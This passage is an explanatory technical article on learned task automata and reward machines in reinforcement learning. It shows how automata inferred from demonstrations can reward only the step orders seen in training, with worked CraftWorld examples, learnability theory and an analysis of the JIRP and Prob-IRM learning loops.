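# Learned task automata that reward only the event orders seen in training

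## What is a learned task automaton, and when is it too narrow?

A task automaton is a finite-state machine that tracks an agent's progress through a task and determines when the task is complete. Task automata are used mostly in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trying actions and collecting numerical rewards. Programming those rewards is laborious and error-prone when a task has several stages, such as fetching materials and then building something from them. Since about 2019, several research groups have therefore tried to infer the automaton from recorded runs of the task. The result is a learned task automaton, and its quality depends heavily on which runs the learner saw. If every run takes the steps in the same order, the learned automaton may treat that order as part of the task. An agent that completes the task just as well in a different order then earns no reward.

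### Events, traces and reward machines

The usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. At each time step the environment is in some state s, the agent picks an action a, the environment moves to a new state s′ with a probability that depends only on s and a, and the agent receives a reward. The agent looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the expected sum of rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less. In the standard model the reward also depends only on the current step, which is a poor fit for tasks that must be done in stages. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that must fetch coffee and deliver it to an office. The agent's position when it enters the office is the same with or without the coffee, so a reward based on position alone would wrongly be the same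 in both cases.

A reward machine adds the missing memory. Its inputs are events, which are high-level occurrences such as "got coffee" or "got wood", rather than raw states such as map coordinates or camera images. A labelling function L maps each step (s, a, s′) to the set of events that hold at that step. The output is a set because two events can coincide, for instance when the coffee machine is in the office. The sequence of these sets over one run is the run's trace. Most steps produce no event, and learners commonly delete empty sets and immediate repetitions, so a run of several hundred steps may shrink to a trace of three or four entries.

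Formally, given a set P of possible events, a reward machine is a tuple ⟨U, u₀, F, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩ in which

- U is a finite set of machine states and u₀ is the initial one;
- F is a finite set of terminal states, separate from U;
- δᵤ : U × 2^P → U ∪ F is the transition function, which takes the current machine state and a set of events (2^P is the collection of all subsets of P) and returns the next machine state;
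- δᵣ is the reward function. In the simple form of the machine it returns a number for each pair of machine state and event set. In the general form it attaches to each machine state a whole reward function over (s, a, s′).

The machine runs alongside the environment. At each step, the agent takes action a, the environment moves from s to s′, the labelling function returns the event set σ = L(s, a, s′), the machine moves from u to δᵤ(u, σ), and the agent receives the reward δᵣ(u, σ). In the coffee task, the machine stays in u₀ until the agent gets coffee, then moves to u₁. When the agent then reaches the office, the machine moves to a terminal state and the agent receives a reward of 1. The agent chooses its actions based on the pair (s, u). Over such pairs, the reward again depends only on the current step, so ordinary algorithms such as Q-learning apply without change. Because its memory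 is finite, a reward machine can distinguish only histories that a finite set of regular expressions can distinguish. It cannot, for example, keep an unlimited count of visits to a place.

Much of the work on learning these machines uses a simpler kind, with one accepting state for success and one rejecting state for unrecoverable failure. *FORM* (Ardon, Parac and colleagues, 2025), for instance, assigns a reward of 1 to transitions into the accepting state and 0 to all others. A run then earns the reward only if its trace leads to the accepting state, so one can judge the machine by comparing the traces it accepts with the traces that actually complete the task.

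### Wood, iron, factory

*Maximally Permissive Reward Machines* (Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, 2024) uses an example from CraftWorld, a Minecraft-like grid in which an agent gathers resources and turns them into objects. To build an iron bridge, the agent must get wood (w) and iron (i), in either order, and then use a factory (f). If each event happens exactly once, there are six possible traces, and two of them, wif and iwf, complete the task. In the other four (wfi, ifw, fwi and fiw), the agent uses the factory before it has both materials.

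The fixed-order automaton for this task is a chain of four states, 0 to 3. It moves from 0 to 1 on w, from 1 to 2 on i, and from 2 to 3 on f, and state 3 is accepting. The free-order automaton has five states, named "nothing", "wood", "iron", "both" and "done" to show what the agent has so far. From "nothing", w leads to "wood" and i leads to "iron". From "wood", i leads to "both", and from "iron", w leads to "both". From "both", f leads to "done", which is accepting.

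Both machines accept the trace wif. The chain goes through states 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the free-order automaton goes through "nothing", "wood", "both" and "done". The free-order automaton also accepts iwf, going through "nothing", "iron", "both" and "done". The chain cannot process the first event of iwf, because state 0 has no transition for i.

What happens next depends on a convention that diagrams of automata often leave out, the unlisted-event rule. There are two common choices.

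Under the *ignore* rule, the machine stays where it is if no outgoing transition matches. *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines its transition function this way. The rule is attractive because an agent may pass the mail room on its way to the coffee machine, and that should not matter. When the chain reads iwf under this rule, i leaves it in state 0, w moves it to state 1, and f leaves it in state 1. The agent has built its bridge, but the machine is still in a state whose only exit is iron. Collecting a second piece of iron and visiting the factory again would bring the reward, because the chain accepts any trace in which w, i and f occur in that order, whatever comes between them, and iwfif is such a trace. But there may not be a second piece. In the delivery task in *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Unordered Tasks* (Levina, Pappas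 and colleagues, 2025), collecting a box clears its cell, and later visits to the cell no longer produce the event. If iron works the same way, the run can never earn its reward.

Under the *reject* rule, a run fails if no outgoing transition matches the event. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations as Probabilistic Automata* (Baert, Leroux and Simoens, 2024) learns machines of this type for robots. The method computes each transition's probability from how often the demonstrations used it, and transitions that never occurred get probability zero. The probability of a trace is the product of the probabilities along its path and the probability of stopping at the end, and the machine accepts a trace only if that product is above zero. A chain under this rule accepts only wif, and iwf fails at its first event.

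The same four-state diagram therefore describes two different machines, depending on the rule. The reject rule prohibits anything the examples leave out. The ignore rule allows detours, but it also lets the run continue after events that ought to end it, unless the machine has an explicit transition to the rejecting state for those events.

### Too narrow, too broad, or both

Let V be the set of valid traces, those that complete the task, and let A be the set of traces that the automaton accepts. The automaton is too narrow, or under-generalised, if some valid trace earns no reward (V ∖ A ≠ ∅). It is too broad, or over-generalised, if some trace earns the reward without completing the task (A ∖ V ≠ ∅). Among the six traces above, the chain has V ∖ A = {iwf} and A ∖ V = ∅, so it is too narrow but not too broad.

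An automaton can accept invalid orders and also fail to accept valid ones. For example, a three-state machine might move on w, then on i, accept at that point, and ignore any event that doesn't advance it. This machine tracks the wood and the iron but not the factory. It accepts wif, but also wfi and fwi, in which the agent uses the factory too early. It fails to accept iwf because it ignores the early iron. So V ∖ A = {iwf} and A ∖ V = {wfi, fwi}.

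Software engineers who infer models of a program's behaviour from its logs face the same two errors and have standard measures for them. *Heuristic-based Mining of Service Behavioral Models from Interaction Traces* (2020) counts as a false positive any behaviour that only the inferred model accepts, and as a false negative any behaviour that only the true model accepts. It reports precision, the share of accepted traces that are valid, and recall, the share of valid traces that the model accepts. Over the six traces, the chain has precision 1 and recall 1/2, the three-state machine has precision 1/3 and recall 1/2, and the free-order automaton scores 1 on both. Precision alone would not distinguish the chain from the free-order automaton.

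Both definitions need a reference point, which includes the environment. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that several reward machines can encode the same reward function, because they need to agree only on the event sequences that the environment permits. If the only iron lies behind a barrier that the agent needs wood to open, iwf cannot happen. On that map, the chain and the free-order automaton assign the same reward to every possible run, so the chain can be too narrow only for other maps.

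Whether an automaton is too narrow also depends on the task. Varricchione and colleagues also allow a rope bridge, which the agent makes from wood and grass in a toolshed. If the task is "build an iron bridge", the five-state automaton is right. If it is "build a bridge", the same automaton is too narrow, because it gives no reward to an agent that builds the rope one. The example below is always the iron bridge, but Varricchione and colleagues make the more general point that a policy that is optimal for the machine is in general optimal for the task only if the machine encodes all the ways of achieving it.

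### Partial orders and how fast they grow

A partial order shows which constraints the task imposes and which the chain adds. It is a set of constraints of the form "this step before that one", written a ≺ b, that is transitive (if a ≺ b and b ≺ c, then a ≺ c) and has no cycles. It need not compare every pair of steps. The iron bridge has the constraints w ≺ f and i ≺ f, but none between w and i. A linearisation is a complete order of the steps that respects all the constraints, and the bridge has two, wif and iwf. The fixed-order automaton adds the constraint w ≺ i, which the task doesn't impose. This makes the order total, meaning that every pair of steps is compared, and leaves wif as the only linearisation.

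A partial order describes a task compactly, but an automaton needs explicit states to track progress through it. If n steps can be done in any order, there are n! linearisations. A chain that accepts one of them needs n + 1 states. An automaton that accepts all of them needs 2^n states, one for each subset of steps the agent may have completed. The iron bridge has two interchangeable steps, hence four subsets, and the factory step adds a fifth state. Levina and colleagues give the same figures for unordered subtasks, 2^N machine states and up to N! completion orders, to explain why learning with reward machines scales badly on such tasks.

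| Interchangeable steps | Valid orders | States in a chain | States in the free-order automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| 5 | 120 | 6 | 32 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 11 | 1,024 |

The number of possible orders soon exceeds any realistic number of demonstrations. In *Reward Machine Inference for Robotic Manipulation* (Baert, Leroux and Simoens, 2024), a simulated robot arm learns block tasks from video. Stacking three blocks in a set order took one demonstration, because only one order exists. Building a three-block pyramid took two, one for each order of the two base blocks. Placing three blocks at three separate locations took six, one for each of the 3! possible orders. The researchers generated these demonstrations with an algorithm and made sure they covered every variation. People who demonstrate a task in the course of their work have no reason to be so thorough,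 and covering every order for five blocks at five locations would take 120 demonstrations.

### What learners learn from

Learners get different kinds of data, and the data limit which of the two errors they can detect. The most informative data label each run by its outcome. *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes goal traces, in which the agent completed the task, dead-end traces, in which it failed beyond repair (in the office example, by breaking a decoration), and incomplete traces, which stopped before either. An automaton is valid for a set of traces if it accepts the goal traces, rejects the dead-end traces, and does neither with the incomplete ones.

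Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, use the same three kinds of trace. They also cut the successful and failed traces into prefixes and add these as further incomplete examples to help prevent over-generalisation. In the iron bridge task, the single successful trace wif yields the incomplete traces w and wi. The three-state machine that omits the factory accepts wi, so these examples rule it out. The fixed-order chain accepts wif but not w or wi, so it fits all of these examples. With the ignore rule, the incomplete traces i and iw would not rule it out either.

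*Learning Reward Machines* (2021), a study of agents that observe only part of their environment, uses sequences of observations, actions and rewards without outcome labels. It limits the number of machine states and scores each machine by how tightly it narrows down which event sets can come next in those sequences, favoring the tightest. Rewards do not affect the score, and neither do event orders that never occur in the sequences.

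In robotics, the learner often has only successful demonstrations. Collecting failures can be challenging and dangerous, as Baert and colleagues note in their paper on probabilistic automata. An automaton that accepts every trace fits successful demonstrations perfectly, so the method itself must restrict what the automaton accepts. Their method does this with the reject rule. Other learners start from a prefix tree, a tree-shaped automaton that stores exactly the observed traces, and loosen it by state merging, which treats two of its states as one. Either way, the initial automaton accepts the demonstrated orders, and the learned one accepts other orders only if the method generalises to them.

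## Why does a learner end up rewarding only the orders it was shown?

A prefix tree accepts exactly the traces it stores, so a learner that starts with one has the narrowest automaton that fits its data. To build the tree, the learner creates a root state for the empty trace, then reads the demonstrations one at a time. For each event, it follows the matching transition if one exists and otherwise adds a transition to a new state. The learner marks the state where each demonstration ends as accepting.

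For the iron bridge, the single demonstration wif produces a tree with four states, one for each beginning of the trace (nothing, w, wi and wif), and wif is the only accepting state. This is the fixed-order chain. If the learner is then shown iwf, it adds a branch with the states i, iw and iwf, because the root has no transition on i. The tree now has seven states and accepts two traces, wif and iwf. A second demonstration of wif would have left the tree as a chain.

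Only one path leads to each state of a tree, so a trace can reach an accepting state only by matching a demonstration event by event. The ignore rule also allows extra events, but a trace has none when every step happens exactly once. In that case, the tree accepts exactly the demonstrated traces under either rule.

The learner can shrink the tree without making it more general. In the seven-state tree, the only way to finish from either wi or iw is f, so the learner can merge those two states, and then merge wif and iwf. The result is the five-state free-order automaton, which still accepts only wif and iwf. That automaton is right because the demonstrations happened to cover both valid orders.

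A learned automaton accepts new orders only if the learner merges states whose recorded continuations differ. Baert and colleagues' method for probabilistic automata merges states by a fixed rule, in which each state stands for the set of sub-goals finished so far, in whatever order. Suppose a task has four interchangeable steps a, b, c and d, and the demonstrations are abcd and badc. Both runs have finished a and b after two events, so they share a state. One run continued with c and the other with d, so the automaton also accepts the undemonstrated orders abdc and bacd, which brings the total to four of the 24 valid orders.

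This kind of merging can never reverse two steps that every demonstration does in the same order. To accept a trace with c before a, the automaton would need a transition on c out of a set that lacks a. The learner adds such a transition only if some demonstration did c before a, and neither did. The method works well when the demonstrations are varied. From nine human demonstrations of building two stacks of two blocks, it learned an automaton that accepts all six valid orders (4!/(2 × 2) = 6, since each stack fixes only which of its own blocks goes first).

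The problem also arises outside reinforcement learning. *PROVIA* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) builds a prefix tree from videos of people correctly carrying out procedures such as cooking or assembly, and uses it to detect mistakes in new videos. It merges states whose recorded continuations look alike, because a plain tree with a separate path for each execution "memorizes the training set". The resulting automaton gives no reward, but a detector that relied on the plain tree would make the same error by flagging a valid new order as a mistake.

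### Why the sample cannot show that the tree is too narrow

A labelled run is evidence against an automaton only if the automaton misclassifies it. The unmerged tree accepts the successful runs in the sample and rejects everything else, so it classifies the whole sample correctly. Adding failed runs does not help, because the tree already rejects them. The chain that accepts only wif, for example, is consistent with a thousand more demonstrations of wif and a thousand failures of the form wfi. Only a successful run in the order iwf can contradict it, and when one arrives, the learner adds a branch that accepts it.

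Guessing narrowly still makes sense when a learner sees only successful demonstrations, because a later demonstration can show that a guess was too narrow but not that it was too broad. The theory of learning from positive examples formalizes this argument and shows how much it depends on the learner receiving more demonstrations.

### Gold and Angluin on learning from successes

In 1967 E. Mark Gold introduced a model of language learning called identification in the limit. *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data* (Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007) surveys the work that followed. A language in this model is any set of strings, so the set of valid traces of a task is a language. The learner receives a *text*, an endless sequence of strings from the language in which every string eventually appears, in any order and with any repetitions. After each string, the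 learner outputs a hypothesis. It identifies the language if, for every text, it changes its hypothesis only finitely many times and settles on a correct one. A class of languages is learnable if a single learner identifies every member.

The class of all finite languages is learnable by memorising. The learner guesses the set of strings it has seen, and once every string in the language has appeared, the guess is correct and never changes. If each step of a task happens exactly once, the set of valid orders is finite, so a prefix tree without merging eventually becomes correct, but only once every valid order has appeared. The learner cannot tell when that has happened. Lange and colleagues note that it is in general undecidable whether the learner has reached its final hypothesis.

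Gold also proved that no learner can identify a class that contains all the finite languages and even one infinite language. Given an infinite language with strings s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on, a teacher can show the learner s₁ repeatedly until it guesses {s₁}, which it must eventually do because {s₁} is a finite language in the class. The teacher then shows s₁ and s₂ until the learner guesses {s₁, s₂}, and so on. Every string of the infinite language eventually appears, so the sequence is a text for that language, yet the learner never stops changing its guess.

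This result applies to task automata as soon as events can repeat. If an agent may gather wood and iron several times before it uses the factory, then wif, wiwif, wiwiwif and infinitely many longer traces are all valid. A learner that memorises traces never settles on a final automaton for such a task. Finite automata can describe every finite set of traces and many infinite ones, so no method that sees only successful runs, however many, can learn every task that an automaton can express. The learner has to assume something about which tasks are possible.

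In 1980 Dana Angluin showed that a learner can identify the right language from examples of its strings if each string belongs to only finitely many languages in the class, a condition called finite thickness. The learner can keep a list of the candidate languages that contain all the examples so far and output their intersection, the strings that belong to all of them. The first example leaves only finitely many candidates, and any candidate that lacks some string of the true language drops out when that string appears. The remaining candidates all contain the true language, which is itself one of them, so their intersection equals the true language.

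Suppose the learner assumes that the iron bridge task is some partial order on w, i and f, with each step done once. The demonstration wif is compatible with seven partial orders, from the empty one, which allows any order, to the total order w ≺ i ≺ f. The true order, with only w ≺ f and i ≺ f, is one of the seven. The only trace that all seven allow is wif, so Angluin's learner outputs the fixed-order chain. A second demonstration, iwf, rules out every partial order that contains w ≺ i. The four that remain all allow wif and iwf but no other trace, so the learner now outputs the true order.

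After one demonstration, this learner gives the same answer as a prefix tree, even though it assumes much more. The stronger assumption reduces the number of demonstrations it needs to learn that other orders are also valid. For five interchangeable steps, the prefix tree needs all 120 orders. A learner that identifies states with sets of finished steps, as Baert and colleagues' does, needs at least 30 demonstrations, even if they are chosen perfectly. There are ten possible pairs of finished steps, each with three possible next steps, and a demonstration can show only one of these 30 transitions. The partial-order learner can learn the task from two demonstrations, an order and its reverse, because together they rule out every constraint that one step must come before another.

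The assumption can also be false. In the demonstrations for one of Baert and colleagues' simulated tests, a robot arm visited four targets around a circle, sometimes clockwise and sometimes counterclockwise. If both directions start from the same target, the smallest partial order that fits them requires only that this target come first. It allows six orders, four of which jump across the circle. Baert and colleagues' automaton would accept only the two circular ones. If the task is to go around the circle, the partial-order learner makes the opposite error by accepting orders it should reject.

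### How many orders a few demonstrations cover

Gold's result concerns learning in the limit, as the number of examples grows without bound, but demonstrations are hard to collect. Five demonstrations of a task with five interchangeable steps cover at most 5 of its 120 valid orders, or 4.2%. If the demonstrator chooses an order at random each time, 120 demonstrations cover about 63% of the orders on average, and covering all of them takes an average of about 644 demonstrations (120 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/120)).

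Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) apply this argument in *LiLo-VLA* to a robot that must pick up M objects and put each one in its place. The 2M actions can be arranged in (2M)! ways, but each object must be picked up before it is placed, which halves the number once per object and leaves (2M)!/2^M valid orders. Two objects have six valid orders. Their longest task has 16 actions on eight objects, and they conclude that covering its valid orders by demonstration is intractable.

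The paper gives "millions" of variations, but for eight objects the formula gives 16!/2⁸, about 82 billion. A robot with one gripper cannot perform most of these, because they require it to pick up a second object while still holding the first. If the robot carries one object at a time, only the order of the objects can vary, which leaves 8! = 40,320 orders. Three of the pick-and-place pairs occur twice in the task, for instance putting tomato sauce in the basket. If the two copies of each pair produce the same events, 5,040 different traces remain. Nobody will record 5,040 demonstrations of one task, so the conclusion holds for any of these counts.

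Yang and colleagues avoid the problem by training the robot on nine separate skills and supplying the sequence as a plan from outside, so the data they need grows with the number of skills, not the number of orders. This is a sensible way to build a robot, but it does not help a learner that has to find out which orders complete the task, because it takes that knowledge as given.

Their premise that a policy must see sufficient coverage of all the valid orders is also stronger than it needs to be for some learners. It is roughly true of a learner that memorises. But a learner that assumes a partial order keeps the constraint a ≺ b if every demonstration has a before b, so for each pair of events that can occur in either order, it needs to see each order only once.

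Five free steps can occur in 120 orders but form only ten pairs. If the demonstrator picks uniformly among the orders, each pair is equally likely to come out either way round, so the chance that m independent demonstrations all agree on a given pair is 2 × (1/2)^m, or 2^(1−m). When they do all agree, the learner infers a false constraint on that pair. The expected number of false constraints after m demonstrations is 10 × 2^(1−m), which is 0.625 for m = 5. The learner may well have no false constraint after seeing 4% of the orders, but a single one would rule out 60 of the 120 valid orders.

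On these assumptions, learning would also be feasible with Yang and colleagues' eight objects. If the robot carries one object at a time, there are 28 pairs of objects, and ten random demonstrations would leave an expected 0.05 false constraints across all the pairs.

### Demonstrators with habits

All of this assumes that the demonstrator shuffles the steps each time. If the demonstrator instead follows a habitual order for each pair of steps 90% of the time, the chance that m demonstrations agree on a pair is 0.9^m + 0.1^m, which is about 0.59 for five demonstrations. The expected number of false constraints is then about 5.9 out of ten.

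| Demonstrations | False constraints expected, random order | False constraints expected, 90% habit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 5 | 8.2 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 7.3 |
| 5 | 0.625 | 5.9 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 3.5 |
| 20 | below 0.001 | 1.2 |

The habitual demonstrator needs 27 demonstrations to bring the expected number of free pairs that look ordered below 0.625, the number a random demonstrator reaches with five. These expectations assume that the demonstrations are independent, but not that the pairs are. In practice the demonstrations may not be independent. If two operators each have their own fixed routine and record 25 runs, the 50 runs contain at most two orders. Even if the two routines are unrelated, half of the free pairs will look ordered on average. If the same instructor taught both operators, all of the free pairs may look ordered.

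People plausibly settle into a habitual order. Someone who has found a sequence that works has little reason to change it, and workers who learned from the same written procedure will tend to follow its numbering. In a fixed room, the shortest route may determine the order. These are arguments rather than measurements, and the 90% in the table is an assumption chosen for illustration.

Yang and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned Pi0.5 on demonstrations that show each task in only one order. Pi0.5 is a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They chose six tasks from LIBERO-Long, an existing set of simulated manipulation tasks, because their steps can be reordered. They then tested the model on the demonstrated order and on a reordered version of each task, with ten trials per version.

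Pi0.5 succeeded in 83% of trials on the demonstrated order and in none on the reordered versions. It often ignored the new instruction and carried out the steps in the order of its training data. Yang and colleagues' system succeeded in 85% of the reordered trials, so the robot was capable of those tasks. A trial counted as a success only if the robot followed the instructed order, so Pi0.5 may still have put the objects where they belonged. Pi0.5 is also a policy that learned movements, whereas a task automaton determines what earns a reward. Still, the experiment is evidence that useful datasets can contain one order where several are possible, and that a learner can mistake that order for a requirement of the task.

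There is some evidence that demonstrations vary in order. Baert and colleagues give variation between operators as a reason for their method, and Wen and colleagues observe that correct executions differ in local order. But a learner still sees only one order for any pair of events that everyone performs in the same order. Baert and colleagues also rely on demonstrators using some orders more often than others. Their automaton treats the more frequent orders as the ones the demonstrator prefers, and their robot follows the most probable transition at each state.

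Habit also undermines the guarantee from learning theory, because a text must eventually contain every string of the language. A demonstrator who always gathers wood before iron produces a text for {wif}, not for {wif, iwf}. On that text the memorising learner converges, as Gold's theorem guarantees, and it reaches the fixed-order chain after a single demonstration.

A learner that uses probabilities can even become more confident in the mistake with more examples. When a step is absent from the n correct executions, Wen and colleagues' automaton gives it a probability of 0.5/(n + 1) and stays in the same state. That probability is about 8% with five executions and about 1% with fifty. The lower figure is reasonable if the fifty people worked in varied orders, because a step that none of them took at that point is probably wrong there. If they all learned the same routine, the probability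 still falls to about 1%, even though the extra 45 recordings provide almost no evidence about whether another order would work.

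## Why does continued training often fail to find the missing orders?

An agent that keeps training keeps producing new traces, which may eventually include the missing orders. Whether finding them would correct the automaton depends on where the agent's reward comes from.

If the learner has only demonstrations, the automaton is the only source of reward. Suppose an agent trains on the fixed-order chain for the iron bridge and happens to build the bridge in the order iwf. The chain outputs 0 and nothing else in the system detects the bridge, so the log looks like that of a failed run. Returning such logs to the learner would make matters worse, because iwf would enter the sample as a failure, which is evidence against the free-order automaton. Further training makes the agent better at wif but doesn't change the chain.

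In other set-ups the environment still reports the true reward, or at least whether the run succeeded. If the trace iwf occurs, its reward of 1 contradicts the chain's output of 0, but the trace may never occur.

### The loop that alternates learning a machine and learning a policy

Two research groups published methods of this second kind in 2019. The algorithm in *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, called JIRP, works as follows:

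1. It starts with an arbitrary reward machine, an empty sample, and one table of action values for each machine state.
2. The agent runs an episode. At each step it usually takes the action with the highest value in the table for the current machine state, and with a small probability ε it takes a random action.
3. After each step, the algorithm updates the current state's table with the reward that the environment paid. It updates the other tables with the rewards that the machine would have output in those states.
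4. At the end of the episode, it compares the observed rewards with the machine's outputs for the same events. If they agree, it returns to step 2.
5. If they differ, it adds the trace to the sample and infers the smallest machine that reproduces the rewards of every trace there. It then resets the tables and returns to step 2.

JIRP prefers the smallest machine that fits, so its first machines reward too many event orders. Suppose the first bridge comes from the order "wif" (wood, iron, factory), with rewards 0, 0, 1. The smallest machine that fits has a single state and outputs 1 for every visit to the factory. The agent learns to go straight to the factory and earns nothing, which contradicts the machine. The next machine has two states and might reward the factory after wood. The agent tries "wf" and again earns nothing. A machine that rewards the factory after iron fails the same way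 on "if".

No two-state machine fits these four traces, but several three-state machines do. One is the fixed-order chain, which needs only three states here because this kind of machine attaches the reward to a transition and has no accepting state. Another moves forward on any material and gives the reward for using the factory after any two, so it also rewards iwf. Both are the same size, so JIRP could return either. If it returns the machine that counts materials, an agent that gathers wood twice will soon expose the error. If it returns the chain, the agent gathers wood, then iron, then uses the factory, and the reward matches the chain's output in every episode.

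JIRP nevertheless provably converges to an optimal policy. The agent takes every available action with a probability of at least ε divided by the number of actions, so every possible run has some chance of occurring and, over infinitely many episodes, almost surely occurs. This includes the run iwf, but the proof doesn't bound how long it takes to appear. The proof also requires episodes of at least 2^(m+1) × (k + 1) − 1 steps, where m is the number of environment states and k the number of states in the true machine. For an office grid of 108 cells and a four-state machine, that is about 3 × 10³³ steps, while episodes in the office experiments had 1,000. The bound covers the worst case, and an agent can build a bridge in far fewer steps.

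The experiments also used a faster version of the algorithm. It collects contradictions and relearns the machine only every 30 or 100 episodes, and it keeps the tables of states that are equivalent in the old and new machines. It also replaces the search for the smallest machine with state merging, which loses the convergence guarantee. In the Minecraft-like tasks, the agent reached an optimal policy within 400,000 steps, or 1,000 episodes of 400 steps. An optimal policy on one map needs only one good order, so this result does not show whether the machine accepted the others.

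In *Learning Reward Machines for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues instead relearn the machine when an unexpected event set occurs. Their agent first takes 200,000 random steps, and the learner fits a machine of up to ten states to the resulting traces. For each machine state and current event set, the learner lists the event sets that came next in the sample. The agent then trains with ε = 0.1. Whenever the next event set is not on the list, the learner adds the current trace to the sample and searches for a new machine. It adopts the new machine only if it fits the enlarged sample better, and the agent then learns a new policy from scratch.

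This trigger can fire earlier than JIRP's. If no trace in the sample starts with iron, the agent's first step onto iron triggers a new search, before the agent has built anything. But the agent still has to go to the iron first, and the learner sets the machine's rewards to the averages in its recorded traces. Those traces contain no evidence that iwf earns a reward until some run completes the task in that order.

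Toro Icarte and colleagues also compared their learned machines with perfect hand-built ones on the same training traces. In most cases the learned machine scored at least as well. It can score better only if the traces lack event sets that the environment allows, so it is much like the too-narrow automaton. The researchers acknowledge this and expect that "our agent will eventually fill those gaps". How soon that happens depends on how the agent explores.

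Later methods keep the same loop. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025) extends JIRP to rewards that vary at random, such as the market price of ore. In this version, a trace contradicts the machine only if some reward in it differs from the average the machine assigns by more than a fixed tolerance. If the tolerance is small compared with the reward for finishing, an unexpected success still triggers relearning.

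### Why the agent exposes one error and not the other

In the bridge example, all three contradictions after the first success came from runs that the machine wrongly rewarded. We should expect this in general. When a machine rewards an invalid run, training steers the agent towards that run, the environment gives no reward, and the learner soon has a contradiction. But training gives the agent no reason to attempt a valid run that the machine doesn't reward. In JIRP, the environment would give the full reward for iwf, but no value in the tables favours that order until the agent has completed it once.

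A similar effect appears in an experiment by Toro Icarte and colleagues, in which an agent must open two locked doors to reach some coffee. An agent with one neural network for the whole task overestimated the value of the coffee room and spent considerable time pushing at the second door without a key. The machine was correct, so the error was in the network. But because the agent went where its estimates were too high, the environment could correct them.

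Once the policy has converged on wif, the agent is very unlikely to produce the missing order by chance. Suppose it takes a random action 10% of the time, choosing uniformly among four directions. The chance that it takes one particular direction other than its preferred one is 0.1/4 = 2.5% per step. If the iron lies eight such steps off the agent's usual route, the chance of taking all eight in a row is 0.025⁸, or about 1.5 × 10⁻¹³.

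| Specific steps off the usual route | Converged policy, 10% random actions | Fully random agent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 16 |
| 4 | 1 in 2.6 million | 1 in 256 |
| 6 | 1 in 4.1 billion | 1 in 4,096 |
| 8 | 1 in 6.6 trillion | 1 in 65,536 |

These figures are for a single path. In an open grid there are 70 ways to combine four steps up with four steps right, which raises the chance to about 1 in 90 billion. The agent might also wander back and forth and still arrive. But even after reaching the iron first, it has to leave its preferred route a second time to produce iwf. Under the ignore rule, the early iron does not count, so once the agent has gathered wood, its policy takes it to iron again instead of to the factory. If there is more iron, the run becomes iwif, which earns the reward from both the environment and the chain and so does not contradict the chain.

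Exploration is much broader early in training because, before any reward has shaped the policy, the agent takes each direction about a quarter of the time. If every one of 200,000 random steps could begin the eight-step path, the agent would complete it about three times on average. With the converged policy, the expected number is about 0.00000003. The agent is therefore most likely to find the missing orders before it has learned to complete the task.

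Relearning the machine can restart this exploration. Toro Icarte and colleagues' agent starts a new policy whenever the machine changes, and the basic version of JIRP resets its tables, so the agent behaves almost at random again for a while. Each wrongly rewarded run that the agent finds therefore leads to some more exploration, which may also reveal a missing order. JIRP's faster version carries over old tables, so it loses part of this benefit. Once the machine no longer rewards wrong runs but still misses some correct orders, the agent stops finding contradictions and the resets stop.

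Demonstrations make the problem worse if the agent starts with a policy copied from them, because it then skips the phase of broad exploration. People often record demonstrations because random behaviour almost never completes the task, and an agent that cannot build a bridge by acting randomly will not find a second way to build one like that either. A learner could instead ask a person whether iwf would count as success, which does not depend on the agent's exploration.

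### When a rare success looks like a sensor error

In the cases so far, a single contradicting trace was enough to change the machine. This is no longer true when the sensors that detect events are unreliable, a setting Parac and colleagues study in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* (October 2026). Their method, Prob-IRM, builds on ISA, which learns subgoal automata that must fit every example exactly. Exact fitting fails with noisy sensors because the machine would have to fit every false reading too.

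In one example, coffee machines occupy two of the 108 cells in an office, and the coffee sensor is 99% accurate. When the sensor fires, the probability that the agent is at a coffee machine is only about 65%, because it can fire by mistake in any of the other 106 cells. A run therefore gives a sequence of probabilities rather than a definite trace. Prob-IRM draws ten definite traces at random from each run and assigns each distinct trace a penalty that grows with how often it was drawn. It then looks for the machine that minimizes the sum of its own size and the penalties for the traces it fails to fit.

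This can lead the learner to ignore rare valid traces. It can leave an example unexplained if the extra states and transitions needed to explain it would count for more than the example's penalty, and it cannot distinguish a trace that is rare because a sensor failed from one that is rare because the agent seldom tries that order. By default, the penalties add up to 3,200, and the learner discards any example whose penalty is below 2. If successful, failed and incomplete traces share the total equally, as the method's class weights suggest, the learner would discard any order that makes up less than about one in 530 of the successful examples.

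Prob-IRM also uses an average to decide when to relearn. At the end of each episode, it computes an error, the negative logarithm of the probability that the machine assigned to the actual outcome. It considers a new machine when the average error since the last relearning exceeds a threshold, 0.6 by default. If the agent completes the task in the order iwf and the machine assigned this success a probability of 1%, the error is 4.6. If the errors in the other episodes are near zero, such runs would have to make up about 13% of all episodes to trigger relearning. One such run in a thousand episodes would raise the average by less than 0.005.

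Prob-IRM also uses reward shaping, which gives extra rewards for moving closer to the accepting state. With the chain and the paper's default settings, an agent that gathers wood first receives an immediate bonus of about 0.97. An agent that gathers iron first receives about −0.02, the same as for a step where nothing happens. Such shaping does not change which policies are optimal for a given machine, but the agent learns the order the chain rewards sooner, which shortens the period of broad exploration.

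Parac and colleagues recognise that the loop narrows its own data. They point out that a policy that exploits the current machine produces traces concentrated on near-optimal paths. The agent may, for instance, collect successful traces along one path only and miss the incomplete and failed traces that the learner needs to identify intermediate states and alternative paths. Their remedy is to generate additional examples from the existing machine:

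1. List every path from the initial state to the accepting state and to the rejecting state.
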